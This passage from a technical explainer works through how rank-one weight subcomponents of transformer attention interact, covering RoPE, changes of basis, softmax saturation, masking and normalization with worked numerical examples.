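| | No rotation | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 |
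|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, query 1 and key 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Coefficient, query 1 and key 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Coefficient, query 2 and key 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Coefficient, query 2 and key 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Score | 4 | −12 | −4 | 12 |

A head with 128 dimensions has 64 such planes of rotation, and each turns at its own speed. With the usual settings, the fastest plane turns by about 57 degrees per token, while the slowest needs more than 50,000 tokens for a full turn. The coefficient is then a sum of 64 waves:

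$$(U^h_{Q,c})^\top R_\tau\, U^h_{K,c'} = \sum_{j=1}^{64} A_j \cos(\varphi_j - \tau\theta_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the speed of plane $j$, $A_j$ is the product of the lengths of the two write vectors' parts in that plane, and $\varphi_j$ is the angle between those parts. If both write vectors lie mostly in slow planes, the coefficient hardly changes over a few hundred tokens, and the pair responds to content wherever it appears. A pair can also favor one offset if many of its waves peak together at that offset. Bushnaq and colleagues found some pairs whose coefficients change strongly with the offset and others whose coefficients are nearly constant.

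### Two measures of interaction

The coefficient alone is a poor guide to how strongly two subcomponents interact. One can double a subcomponent's write vector and halve its read vector without changing the rank-one matrix they form, but doing so doubles all of its coefficients. Bushnaq and colleagues correct for this in their static interaction strength, which they calculate for every pair, head and offset:

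$$S^h_{c,c'}(\tau) = \eta_{Q,c}\,\eta_{K,c'}\,\lVert V_{Q,c}\rVert\,\lVert V_{K,c'}\rVert\; (U^h_{Q,c})^\top R_\tau\, U^h_{K,c'}$$

Multiplying the coefficient by the lengths of the two read vectors cancels any such rescaling. In the example without rotation, query 1 and key 1 have a coefficient of 2 and read vectors of length 1 and about 1.41, so their strength is about 2.83.

The factors $\eta$ are signs, either 1 or −1. They are needed because reversing both vectors of a subcomponent also leaves its matrix unchanged but flips the sign of its coefficients. The relevant sign can't be determined from the weights, so Bushnaq and colleagues use the sign of the subcomponent's average activation on the tokens where it is causally important. They admit that using data is a slight cheat, since the measure is meant to depend on the weights alone. If key 2 in the example usually has a negative activation,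 its interaction with query 2 gets a strength of −2. This is correct because the pair usually lowers the score.

The static strength uses one sign per subcomponent, but some subcomponents seem to do one job at positive activations and another at negative ones. For these, the static strength has the wrong sign on one of the two jobs. The length of a read vector can also mislead, because a long read vector has little effect if the tokens' vectors barely vary in its direction.

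The last step makes the heads comparable. For each head, Bushnaq and colleagues subtract the average static strength $\mu_h$ over all pairs and offsets and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_h$:

$$\frac{S^h_{c,c'}(\tau) - \mu_h}{\sigma_h}$$

Adding the same number to all of a head's scores for one query leaves its attention pattern unchanged, but doubling the scores makes the pattern sharper. For example, doubling scores of 2, 1 and 0 raises the first token's share of the attention from 67 to 87 per cent. Their argument that differences in scale or average between heads are irrelevant, because each head applies its own softmax, is therefore only partly true. A standardized value of 3 means that the interaction is unusually strong for its head, but it could still have less influence there than a value of 2 has in another head. Because standardization subtracts the average, a value of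 zero represents an average interaction rather than no interaction.

The second measure, data-dependent interaction strength, is simply the pair's term in the expansion for two particular tokens:

$$D^h_{c,c'}(t,s) = (V_{Q,c}\cdot n_t)\,\Big((U^h_{Q,c})^\top R_\tau\, U^h_{K,c'}\Big)\,(V_{K,c'}\cdot n_s), \qquad \tau = t-s$$

The data-dependent measure needs no corrections, because the activations already include the lengths and signs. In the example without rotation, its values are the contributions 4, 0, 4 and −4. The static measure is suited to searching all pairs for interesting candidates, while the data-dependent one shows whether a candidate raises or lowers the score on real text. Bushnaq and colleagues also add up the contributions of a few selected pairs and recompute the attention pattern from that partial sum. This calculation uses the scores of one layer and doesn't test how the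 network's output would change.

### Values and outputs

The expansion of the OV circuit works the same way, except that the head slices are in different places. A value subcomponent reads from the residual stream and writes into the heads, so its write vector has a slice for each head. An output subcomponent reads from the heads and writes to the residual stream, so the slices belong to its read vector. Substituting both sums into the product gives

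$$W^h_O W^h_V = \sum_{c,c'} U_{O,c'}\,\big(V^h_{O,c'} \cdot U^h_{V,c}\big)\, V_{V,c}^\top$$

where the subscript $V$ marks the value matrix and the subscript $O$ the output matrix. The coefficient is now the dot product of the value subcomponent's write vector with the output subcomponent's read vector. It does not depend on the offset, because RoPE rotates only queries and keys. With the attention pattern included, head $h$ adds the following to the residual stream at token $t$:

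$$\sum_{c,c'} U_{O,c'}\,\big(V^h_{O,c'} \cdot U^h_{V,c}\big) \sum_{s\le t} a^h_{t,s}\,(V_{V,c}\cdot n_s)$$

The inner sum is an average of the value subcomponent's activations, weighted by attention. Suppose a head gives 75 per cent of its attention to one token and 25 per cent to another, and a value subcomponent has activations of 4 and 8 on them. The average is 5. If its write vector is (1, 1) and an output subcomponent's read vector is (2, 0), the coefficient is 2, and the pair adds 10 times the output subcomponent's write vector to the residual stream. The same pair can occur in other heads with different coefficients and averages. Each contribution is a multiple of the same write vector, so one number describes the pair's total contribution.

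For a fixed attention pattern, the head's output is linear in the values. Doubling a value subcomponent's activations doubles its contribution to the output, and the contributions of different subcomponents add up. This makes the OV circuit easier to analyze than the QK circuit, whose scores pass through softmax. But the attention pattern stays fixed only if the query and key matrices and their inputs do. Masking a query subcomponent can change the attention weights, and therefore how much of each value the head moves.

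### What masks can switch off

Masks belong to single subcomponents, and each token has its own set. In a masked run, the contribution of a query and key pair becomes

$$m_{Q,c}(t)\; m_{K,c'}(s)\; D^h_{c,c'}(t,s)$$

if the inputs $n_t$ and $n_s$ stay the same. A query mask of 0.5 and a key mask of 0.5 leave a quarter of the pair's contribution. This affects the random masks in training. If both subcomponents have a causal importance of 0, their masks average one half, but the product of two independent masks averages one quarter.

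Because of this multiplication, no choice of masks can switch off one pair and leave all others unchanged. At an offset of 1 in the example, the score of −12 is the sum of three contributions of −4: query 1 with key 2, query 2 with key 1, and query 2 with key 2. Switching off only query 2 with key 2 would change the score to −8. But removing query 2 also removes its pair with key 1, and removing key 2 also removes its pair with query 1, so either removal changes the score to −4. After full removals, every remaining query subcomponent is still paired with every remaining key subcomponent. In the second layer of the four-layer model, 63 masks at a pair of positions control 720 pairs. Each mask also acts on every head at once, because it multiplies the whole write vector, including all of its slices.

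A subcomponent's causal importance therefore covers all of its partners at once. If a query subcomponent matters because of one key subcomponent, its mask must stay at 1, and its other pairs can then vary only through the masks on their keys. Training tests those pairs well when the keys are unimportant, because it tries many masks on them, but it can't test a pair whose members are both important, because both masks stay at 1 in every permitted run. Suppose query 1 matters only through key 1, and query 2 only through key 2. All four subcomponents are important, so no permitted mask can reveal that query 1 doesn't need key 2. The data-dependent strength can help if the unnecessary pair contributes almost nothing, but a large contribution could still be irrelevant to the output.

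A query subcomponent can have a high activation but no causal importance when no earlier token activates a suitable key subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that responds to most forms of "to be" but is usually causally important only after words such as "it" or "there".

Masks on value and output subcomponents multiply in the same way, with the value mask taken at the token the head reads from and the output mask at the token it writes to. In the example with activations of 4 and 8, setting both subcomponents' masks to one half at both tokens lowers the contribution from 10 to 2.5. Removing the value subcomponent only at the first token leaves 25 per cent of 8, which is 2, and the contribution drops to 4. Removing the value subcomponent everywhere lowers the contribution by 10, as does removing the output subcomponent or removing both.

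### Changing the basis inside a head

Queries and keys exist in a 128-dimensional space inside the head, and nothing outside the head ever reads them directly. One can therefore transform them in opposite ways without affecting the scores. Without RoPE, for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(M W^h_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W^h_K) = (W^h_Q)^\top M^\top M^{-\top} W^h_K = (W^h_Q)^\top W^h_K$$

where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose. The simplest case is to multiply all queries by 10 and divide all keys by 10. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, prove that each head can have its own matrix $M$. With 128 dimensions, $M$ has 16,384 free entries, which is a twelfth of the 196,608 query and key weights in each head of the four-layer model.

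Two networks that differ only in this way behave identically, so an explanation of one should also be an explanation of the other. Applying $M$ to the query matrix changes each query subcomponent to $(M U^h_{Q,c})\,V_{Q,c}^\top$. The read vector stays the same and the write vector changes. The key's write vector becomes $M^{-\top} U^h_{K,c'}$, and the two changes cancel in the coefficient:

$$(M U^h_{Q,c}) \cdot (M^{-\top} U^h_{K,c'}) = U^h_{Q,c} \cdot U^h_{K,c'}$$

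In the example without rotation, one can choose

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The write vector of query 2 changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and that of key 1 changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1). The other two don't change. The four coefficients are still 2, 0, 1 and 2, but the angle between the two query write vectors shrinks from 45 degrees to about 27. So the length of a write vector and whether two query subcomponents write in similar directions both depend on an arbitrary choice of basis.

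The static and data-dependent interaction strengths pass this test because they use only read vectors, coefficients and activations. Bushnaq and colleagues also multiply each query subcomponent's activation by the length of its write vector to make activations comparable, but the result depends on the arbitrary basis. They use the length of each slice as a first sign that a subcomponent works across several heads, and describe this as only indirect evidence. It is even weaker because the slices can be rescaled. Multiplying a single head's queries by 10 and dividing its keys by 10 would make every query subcomponent appear to be concentrated in that head, although the head would behave exactly as before.

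However, the basis of a trained network isn't completely random. Karbevski and Mijoski note that weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, favors some of the equivalent versions over others. For instance, it discourages the version with huge queries and tiny keys.

A good decomposition of one version also gives a good decomposition of the other. If we transform the write vectors along with the matrices and keep the predicted importances the same, every masked run produces the same output, and the reconstruction and minimality losses don't change. The loss on $\Delta$ can change, because it sums squared weights, which depend on the basis. Training could therefore find different subcomponents for two equivalent networks. A singular value decomposition of the query matrix alone would also generally give different pieces for the two.

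Karbevski and Mijoski's experiments suggest that the way a head divides its computation between queries and keys is partly arbitrary. They trained small GPT-style models with the query matrix fixed at the identity, so that each head's queries were a slice of the normalized residual stream. The best-known configuration, with 8 per cent fewer weights outside the embeddings, reached a validation loss of 2.944, the same as the standard model. To match it, they had to halve the attention scores and raise the learning rate, and they haven't yet repeated the comparison with several random seeds. Removing the query matrix requires more than a change of basis inside each head, because the heads jointly use the whole residual stream. With the query matrix fixed, training can shape the attention scores only through the key matrix and the vectors that reach it, so a decomposition would have no learned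 query mechanisms to find.

Morrow shows that multiplying the value matrix by $M$ and the output matrix by $M^{-1}$ leaves their product unchanged. This does not change the value subcomponents' read vectors, the output subcomponents' write vectors or the coefficients, but it does change the value subcomponents' write vectors and the output subcomponents' read vectors, which combine inside the head.

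### What RoPE rules out

RoPE places a rotation between the query and the key, so $M$ and its inverse are no longer next to each other. They cancel at every offset only if

$$M^\top R_\tau = R_\tau M^\top \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

The matrix in the last example fails this condition. At an offset of 1, it changes the four coefficients from 0, 4, −1 and 2 to −2, 4, −3 and 4, and the score from −12 to −28.

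With RoPE, a head's query and key weights can still be changed by one rotation and one rescaling in each two-dimensional plane without affecting what the attention block computes. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that these are the only such changes, apart from reordering the heads. The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same QK circuits, which holds for almost all weights. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 planes with two free numbers each, so RoPE reduces its free numbers from 16,384 to 128. The usual RoPE settings rotate every plane at a different speed. If two planes rotated at the same speed, they could mix with each other and would have eight free numbers instead of four, according to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026).

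Write vectors are therefore more meaningful in a RoPE model, including the four-layer model, than in a model without RoPE. Within a single plane, any transformation that preserves the attention scores turns every query write vector by the same angle and stretches it by the same factor. The angle between two of these vectors in that plane, and the ratio of their lengths, are therefore real properties of the network. Their similarity across the whole head is still arbitrary because the planes can be stretched by different amounts. A whole head can also still be rescaled, so the objection to comparing lengths across heads still applies.

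RoPE doesn't touch the values, so the value and output matrices keep all 16,384 free numbers per head. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that rotates a model's internal coordinates to make its weights easier to store at low precision, uses this freedom. It doesn't use the rotations that RoPE leaves for queries and keys, because they are too few to be useful.

### When heads share keys

The four-layer model has separate keys and values for every head. Many larger models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. The expansion still works, with $g(h)$ for the key head that query head $h$ uses:

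$$(U^h_{Q,c})^\top R_\tau\, U^{g(h)}_{K,c'}$$

Suppose the four-layer model had six query heads but only two key heads. A key write vector would have two slices instead of six, or 256 entries instead of 768. The 15 query and 48 key subcomponents would still form 720 pairs, and each pair would still have six coefficients at each offset, 4,320 in total, because each query head has its own slice of every query write vector. But a pair's three coefficients within one group would all use the same key slice, so any differences between them would come from the queries. *MetaSteer* (2026), which changes a model's behavior by adjusting its attention matrices, likewise describes how one change on the key side alters the attention patterns of all query heads in the group, each in its own way.

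The freedom to change basis shrinks further because all query heads in a group must use the same $M$, since their shared key can compensate for only one. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) shows this for simple rescaling, which needs one common factor per group. In the hypothetical model with two key heads, a change of basis for the layer's queries and keys would have 256 free numbers instead of 768, and one for its values and outputs would have 32,768 instead of 98,304. Stretching the queries of one head now also stretches those of the other heads in its group, so a query subcomponent with a much longer slice in one of these heads acts more strongly on the shared keys there, at least within a single RoPE plane.

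## What does softmax do to the effect of a component?

The contributions of subcomponent pairs add up exactly in the attention scores, but not in the attention pattern that softmax computes from them.

Suppose a head has one query subcomponent and three key subcomponents, and the querying token can attend to two tokens. Key 1 adds 2 to the first token's score and nothing to the second's, or (2, 0) for short. Key 2 adds (1, 1) and key 3 adds (0, 2). These amounts already include the division by the square root of the head's dimension. The total scores are (3, 3), so the head divides its attention evenly. Removing subcomponents has the following results:

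| Subcomponents removed | Scores | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Key 1 | (1, 3) | 0.12, 0.88 |
| Key 2 | (2, 2) | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Key 3 | (3, 1) | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Keys 1 and 3 | (1, 1) | 0.50, 0.50 |
| The query, or all three keys | (0, 0) | 0.50, 0.50 |

Removing key 1 or key 3 alone moves 38 per cent of the attention from one token to the other, but removing both restores the even pattern. Removing the query subcomponent does not change the attention pattern, although every score depends on that subcomponent.

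### Equal contributions cancel

Key 2 has no effect because it adds the same amount to both scores. Adding a number $c$ to every score multiplies every exponential in the softmax by $e^c$, and this factor cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(z_s + c)}{\sum_{s'} \exp(z_{s'} + c)} = \frac{e^c \exp(z_s)}{e^c \sum_{s'} \exp(z_{s'})} = \frac{\exp(z_s)}{\sum_{s'} \exp(z_{s'})}$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Key 1's contribution of (2, 0) has the same effect as (1, −1) or (0, −2), so "draws attention to the first token" and "pushes attention away from the second" describe the same effect. Subtracting each key's average contribution makes the three keys easier to compare. The results are (1, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 1), which shows that the contributions of keys 1 and 3 are opposites.

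Whether a contribution cancels depends on which tokens are available. Suppose the prompt has a third token, which gets a score of 3 from some other subcomponent and nothing from keys 1 to 3. With scores of (3, 3, 3), each token receives a third of the attention. Removing key 2 changes the scores to (2, 2, 3) and the attention pattern to 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, although removing it had no effect when the prompt contained only the first two tokens.

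A key bias $b_K$ always cancels in a model without RoPE, because it adds the same term, $q \cdot b_K$, to all of a query's scores. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, checked this on RoBERTa and BART, two families of language models without RoPE. They replaced the key biases with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers. This changed the entries of the final hidden states by at most about 0.0001, which they attribute to rounding errors. Replacing the query biases in the same way changed some entries by up to 100 in one of the models. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, random key biases left RoBERTa-large's accuracy at 90.6 per cent, while random query biases cut it to 41 per cent.

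RoPE can give the key bias an effect because standard implementations rotate the key after adding the bias. The extra term is $q^\top R_\tau b_K$, which changes with the offset $\tau$. In the earlier example where RoPE turns vectors by 90 degrees per token, a query of (2, 0) and a key bias of (1, 0) would add 2, 0, −2 and 0 to the scores at offsets 0 to 3. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) derives the same kind of term in the difference between the scores of two keys at different positions. That term depends on the bias and the two positions but not on which objects the keys represent.

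The same reasoning applies to a key subcomponent with a nearly constant activation. In the second layer of the four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a key subcomponent that was causally important on 99.8 per cent of tokens. Together with a query subcomponent that was important on 96.7 per cent, it raises the scores of recent tokens in several heads. If the key subcomponent had the same activation on every token, this pair could affect the attention pattern only through RoPE.

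### Keys compete for attention

If all scores except that of token $s$ stay fixed, its share of the attention follows a simple S-shaped curve:

$$a_s = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(L_s - z_s)}, \qquad L_s = \log \sum_{s' \ne s} \exp(z_{s'})$$

The number $L_s$ summarizes the scores of all the tokens other than $s$. If there is only one other token, $L_s$ is that token's score. When $z_s$ equals $L_s$, token $s$ receives half of the attention. The curve is steep near this point and almost flat far from it, so subtracting 2 from a score can change the attention pattern a lot or hardly at all.

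In the example, removing key 1 lowers the first token's share from 50 to 12 per cent. If another subcomponent had added 4 to that token's score, the same removal would lower its share only from 98 to 88 per cent. If instead a third token had a score of 8, the first token would start with less than 1 per cent of the attention, and removing key 1 would make almost no difference.

In all three cases, though, key 1 multiplies the ratio of the first token's share to the second token's share by the same factor, $e^2$, or about 7.4. Song and Zhong (2024) point out in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* that the exponential turns terms added to a score into factors multiplied together. Effects on the logarithm of such a ratio therefore add up exactly. But the head multiplies the values by the shares themselves, and effects on the shares generally don't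 add up.

The original example doesn't show this because it is symmetrical. Removing key 1 lowers the first token's share by 38 points, removing key 3 raises it by 38 points, and removing both leaves it unchanged, which matches the sum of the separate effects. With the additional 4 in the first token's score, removing key 1 lowers the share by 10.1 points and removing key 3 raises it by 1.6 points. These effects add up to a drop of 8.6 points, but removing both leaves the share unchanged.

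Competition between pairs of subcomponents may explain a finding by Bushnaq and colleagues. One pair raises the scores of earlier punctuation marks, line breaks and similar tokens in most heads of the second layer, and its interaction is strongest at longer offsets. Yet one head seems able to keep attending to such tokens at quite long offsets, while in the others the attention is noticeable only over shorter distances. They suggest that other pairs may outweigh this one at long distances, but they didn't test this by removing those pairs.

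### Gradients miss large effects

Suppose two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, so the first receives 99.995 per cent of the attention. The gradient of the first token's share with respect to its score is the product of the two shares, about 0.000045. If a single subcomponent pair provides the whole 10, a linear estimate of the effect of removing it is 10 times this gradient, a drop of about 0.00045. Removing the pair actually makes the scores equal and lowers the share by about 0.5, which is 1,100 times the estimate.

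Softmax is saturated here, so even a fairly large change in the score has little effect at first. Removing half of the score still leaves the first token with 99.3 per cent of the attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a small share $\alpha$ becomes large only when the score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 10 for the second token's share of 0.000045. Gradients can also overestimate an effect. In the three-key example, the gradient at the even pattern is 0.25, so the estimated drop from removing key 1 is 0.5, while the true drop is 0.38.

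These errors occur in real models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of a model's activations with those from another prompt. On Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, the method gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large true effects. Replacing these queries and keys often changed the attention pattern considerably, which suggests that saturation caused the errors.

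Gradients can vanish for a second reason. Let $y$ be one of the model's outputs and $g_s$ the rate at which $y$ changes with token $s$'s share of the attention. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient with respect to the score as

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_s} = a_s \sum_{s' \ne s} a_{s'}\,(g_s - g_{s'}).$$

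In a saturated softmax, the product $a_s a_{s'}$ is tiny for every pair of tokens, so the gradient is small. The gradient is also small if all the tokens that receive much attention have the same $g$, for instance because their values are alike. Removing one token's score then moves attention to another token that supplies the same information. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it on all inputs and in all the language models they tested.

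For example, take three tokens with scores of 10, 10 and 5 and value activations of 1, 1 and 0. The average value, weighted by attention, is 0.997. Setting either of the first two scores to zero lowers it only to 0.993, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0.013. The gradient estimates for the two scores add up to a drop of 0.03, while the true drop is 0.98. In this case, setting each score to zero separately is no better than using gradients, because both methods make two decisive scores look unimportant.

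### Uniform attention after removal

A head that has lost all its query and key subcomponents attends evenly, so it still outputs the plain average of all the values. At the end of the four-layer model's 512-token context, each token would receive about 0.2 per cent of the attention. If there were only two tokens, with value activations of 4 and 8, a value subcomponent would still contribute its average activation of 6. Silencing the head requires removing its value or output subcomponents.

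Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2-small on just two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. They found 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99 per cent reduction in size. They caution, however, that a low count for a head's query and key matrices could mean either that the head is unnecessary or that its function is to average.

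Removing only the query subcomponents or only the key subcomponents of a GPT-2 head doesn't always make its attention uniform, because SPD leaves the query and key biases in place. Removing all the key subcomponents makes every key equal to the key bias, so all scores for a given query are equal. Removing all the query subcomponents makes every query equal to the query bias, which can still give different scores to different keys. In a model with both RoPE and these biases, even removing both sets of subcomponents could leave higher scores at certain offsets.

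A masked run can also have a very different attention pattern from the original and still give the right output. Christensen and Smith decomposed a two-layer toy model whose only task is to predict the last token of a sequence. When they kept only the important subcomponents, the output error was about 0.0001, but the KL divergence between the original and masked attention patterns was 0.385 in the first layer. That is slightly more than the KL divergence between a 0.88/0.12 split of attention over two tokens and an even split. The patterns probably differ because the first layer's query subcomponent is active almost only at the one token where the task requires it. At the other tokens, the masked head attends evenly, which doesn't affect the answer.

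A changed attention pattern can also be harmless because of the values. If two tokens have identical values, shifting attention from one to the other doesn't change the head's output. Shifts among larger groups of tokens can also cancel once the attention weights are multiplied by the values. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) separates an attention pattern into a part that disappears in this multiplication and a part that contributes to the output. The first part exists whenever the sequence has more tokens than the values have dimensions. A head of the four-layer model has 128-dimensional values, so a query with 512 available tokens has at least 383 independent directions in which its pattern can change without affecting the head's output.

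### What it means to call a piece unimportant

In the three-key example, suppose that the two tokens have different values and that the model's output depends on the even pattern. Keys 1 and 3 are then important under the strict rule that unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination, because keeping one without the other makes the pattern uneven. Key 2 and the query subcomponent are unimportant, because the scores remain equal whatever their masks are. Removing all four subcomponents at once makes them all seem unimportant, because the pattern stays even.

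Oddly, keys 1 and 3 are important and the query subcomponent isn't, even though the keys have an effect only through it. The head would also attend evenly with no subcomponents. The strict rule counts the two keys as important because they have to balance each other whenever the query subcomponent is present. So the important subcomponents don't always form a complete mechanism, and here they include the two keys but not the query they match.

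Redundancy makes the choice of important subcomponents ambiguous. In the example with scores of 10, 10 and 5, suppose one key subcomponent provides the first 10 and another provides the second. If the first stays, removing any amount of the second has little effect, and vice versa. Both choices satisfy the strict rule to within a small error, and the minimality loss gives no reason to prefer either.

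An importance of 0 therefore means that a subcomponent can be removed on this input as long as the important ones stay. It may still contribute to the scores, and removing it may do harm on another prompt. Anyone who wants to delete weights permanently would have to test the deletion on many prompts.

### Removing pieces instead of using gradients

The most direct workaround is to remove the subcomponents and rerun the model, as SPD and VPD do. In the example with scores of 10 and 0, this measures the drop of 0.5 that the gradient does not show.

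There are too many possible combinations of removals to test them all. For one query token and one key token in the second layer of the four-layer model, the 63 query and key subcomponents in use allow about nine quintillion combinations of full removals, before counting partial ones. Random and adversarial masks can test only a small sample. Testing single subcomponents takes much less computation but misses self-repair. Averages can also hide effects. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponents from this layer one at a time, only one had a clearly visible effect on average attention at each offset. The others might still matter on particular prompts, because a removal that shifts attention toward a token on some prompts and away from it on others would hardly change the average.

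A compromise that takes less computation is to recompute the softmax exactly after replacing a query or key and use gradients only for the rest of the model, as Kramár and colleagues do. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model, and their estimates missed far fewer of the important queries and keys as a result. But the method changes one query or key at a time, so it can still miss redundancy between keys.

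Edin and colleagues address this redundancy by calculating the softmax gradient as if the scores were closer together. For instance, dividing scores of 10 and 0 by 5 changes the attention weights from 0.99995 and 0.00005 to 0.88 and 0.12. This brings more tokens into the calculation, including some whose values differ, so the gradient no longer vanishes. They chose the technique by experiment, to approximate the effect of removing several scores at once. Combined with two other changes to the gradient calculation, it gave the best results on a public benchmark for finding the parts of a model behind a given behavior. The technique is still an approximation, and it doesn't identify which scores can substitute for one another.

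### Holding the attention pattern fixed

One can also record the attention pattern from the original run and hold it fixed while changing other components. The effects of value subcomponents are then additive up to the head's output. This is useful for studying what a head moves for a given attention pattern.

With a fixed attention pattern, removing any query or key subcomponent has no effect by construction, so this approach can't explain why the head attends where it does. Suppose the two tokens in the three-key example have value activations of 4 and 8. Their average is 6, and removing key 1 would raise it to about 7.5, but the fixed pattern keeps it at 6. Edin and colleagues object to a similar shortcut, which treats the attention pattern as constant when calculating gradients, because it discards potentially crucial information.

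How much of an effect is lost by fixing the attention patterns depends on the experiment. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, replacing a model's whole activation vector at a token with the vector from another prompt had 90 per cent of its usual effect when the attention patterns were fixed, so the values and the later layers accounted for most of the effect. But when the experiment replaced only a learned part of the vector, the portion of the effect that didn't follow the intended route ran largely through the attention pattern at the position where the answer was read off. Removing a weight subcomponent differs from both of these changes, so the 90 per cent figure may not apply to it.

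### Explaining scores instead of patterns

A third workaround is to explain only the scores before the softmax, where the contributions of subcomponent pairs add up exactly. Other methods explain scores using features of the activations instead of pieces of the weights. Song and Zhong use a simpler split, separating each token's vector into a position part and a context part. In GPT-2, this split reveals causes that the attention pattern alone doesn't show. Some heads attend to neighboring tokens mainly because of position, while others attend to identical tokens mainly because of context.

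However, a large contribution to a score isn't necessarily a large influence on the pattern. Key 2 contributes a third of each token's score in the three-key example and has no effect on the pattern. Comparing two tokens avoids this problem, because the difference between their scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares:

$$\log \frac{a_1}{a_2} = z_1 - z_2 = 2 + 0 - 2 = 0$$

The three terms are the contributions of keys 1, 2 and 3, and together they fully explain why the two tokens receive equal attention. They don't determine how much attention the two tokens receive, because a third token with a high score could receive nearly all of the attention.

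Calculating a pattern from selected pairs has the same limitation. If key 1's contribution were the only one, the head's pattern would be 0.88 and 0.12, but these values aren't key 1's share of the actual pattern. We also can't tell from the scores alone whether the head's attention pattern affects the model's output.

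## What does normalization do to the effect of a component?

An attention score splits exactly into contributions from subcomponent pairs as long as the normalized vectors of the two tokens stay the same. But these vectors depend on everything that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, so removing one subcomponent can change the contributions of pairs in later layers. Even pairs that read nothing it wrote can be affected, because normalization divides each vector by its size. The other steps of normalization are linear and don't cause this effect.

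### What folds into the weights

Besides dividing, both variants of normalization multiply each entry by a learned scale, and LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries and adds a learned bias. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that one can fold everything except the division into neighboring layers, which means multiplying it into their weight matrices in advance, without changing the network's output. The two variants are then equivalent.

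Subtracting the average is itself a matrix multiplication. For vectors with two entries,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

One can apply this matrix in advance to everything that writes to the residual stream. That changes the write vectors of the subcomponents there but not their read vectors.

The learned scales $g$ fold into the matrix that follows the normalization. A subcomponent of that matrix still has rank one, and only its read vector changes:

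$$U V^\top \mathrm{diag}(g) = U\,(g \odot V)^\top$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. If the scales are 2 and 0.5, folding them into the read vector (1, 1) gives (2, 0.5). The activation stays the same because the input no longer includes the scales, and every masked run gives the same output. But the length of the read vector grows from 1.41 to 2.06. The static interaction strength depends on this length, so folding can change the ranking of pairs by static strength. It does not change the data-dependent strength.

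LayerNorm's bias passes through the next matrix and becomes an extra bias on the queries, keys and values. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, decompose biases together with weights by appending a constant 1 to each token's vector. In GPT-2-small, this turns a head's 768 by 768 QK circuit into a 769 by 769 matrix. The extra row and column hold the products of the query bias with the key weights and of the key bias with the query weights, and the corner holds the product of the two biases. The 1 has to be appended after normalization, because the division would otherwise rescale it.

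### Dividing by the vector's size

With the scales folded in, RMSNorm is $x/\rho(x)$, where $\rho(x)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $x$, which we call the size of $x$. In the earlier example, removing the piece that wrote the 4 in (3, 4) cuts the size from 3.54 to 2.12, so the first entry of the normalized vector rises from 0.85 to 1.41.

For a piece that wrote the vector $w$, the result of removing it is

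$$\frac{x-w}{\rho(x-w)} = \frac{\rho(x)}{\rho(x-w)}\left(\frac{x}{\rho(x)}-\frac{w}{\rho(x)}\right).$$

The bracket is the original normalized vector minus the piece's share. The factor in front, 1.67 in the example, multiplies everything that remains. This factor can be smaller than 1. For example, if the piece had written (0, −4) and the others (3, 8), removing the piece would raise the size from 3.54 to 6.04 and lower the first entry of the normalized vector from 0.85 to 0.50.

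A piece can affect the output just by changing the vector's size. Suppose a word's logit (its score before the final softmax) depends only on the first entry. The piece that wrote the 4 contributes nothing to this logit directly, but it lowers the logit from 1.41 to 0.85. A network could use such pieces to control its confidence, because dividing all logits by a larger number makes the predicted probabilities more even. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that proposes such a role for normalization in language models.

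### Queries, keys and values

Attention uses the size of the querying token and the size of each token it might attend to. Without biases, and with the scales folded in, the score is

$$z_{t,s} = \frac{x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s}{\rho(x_t)\,\rho(x_s)\,\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

RoPE inserts a rotation between the two weight matrices but leaves both sizes where they are.

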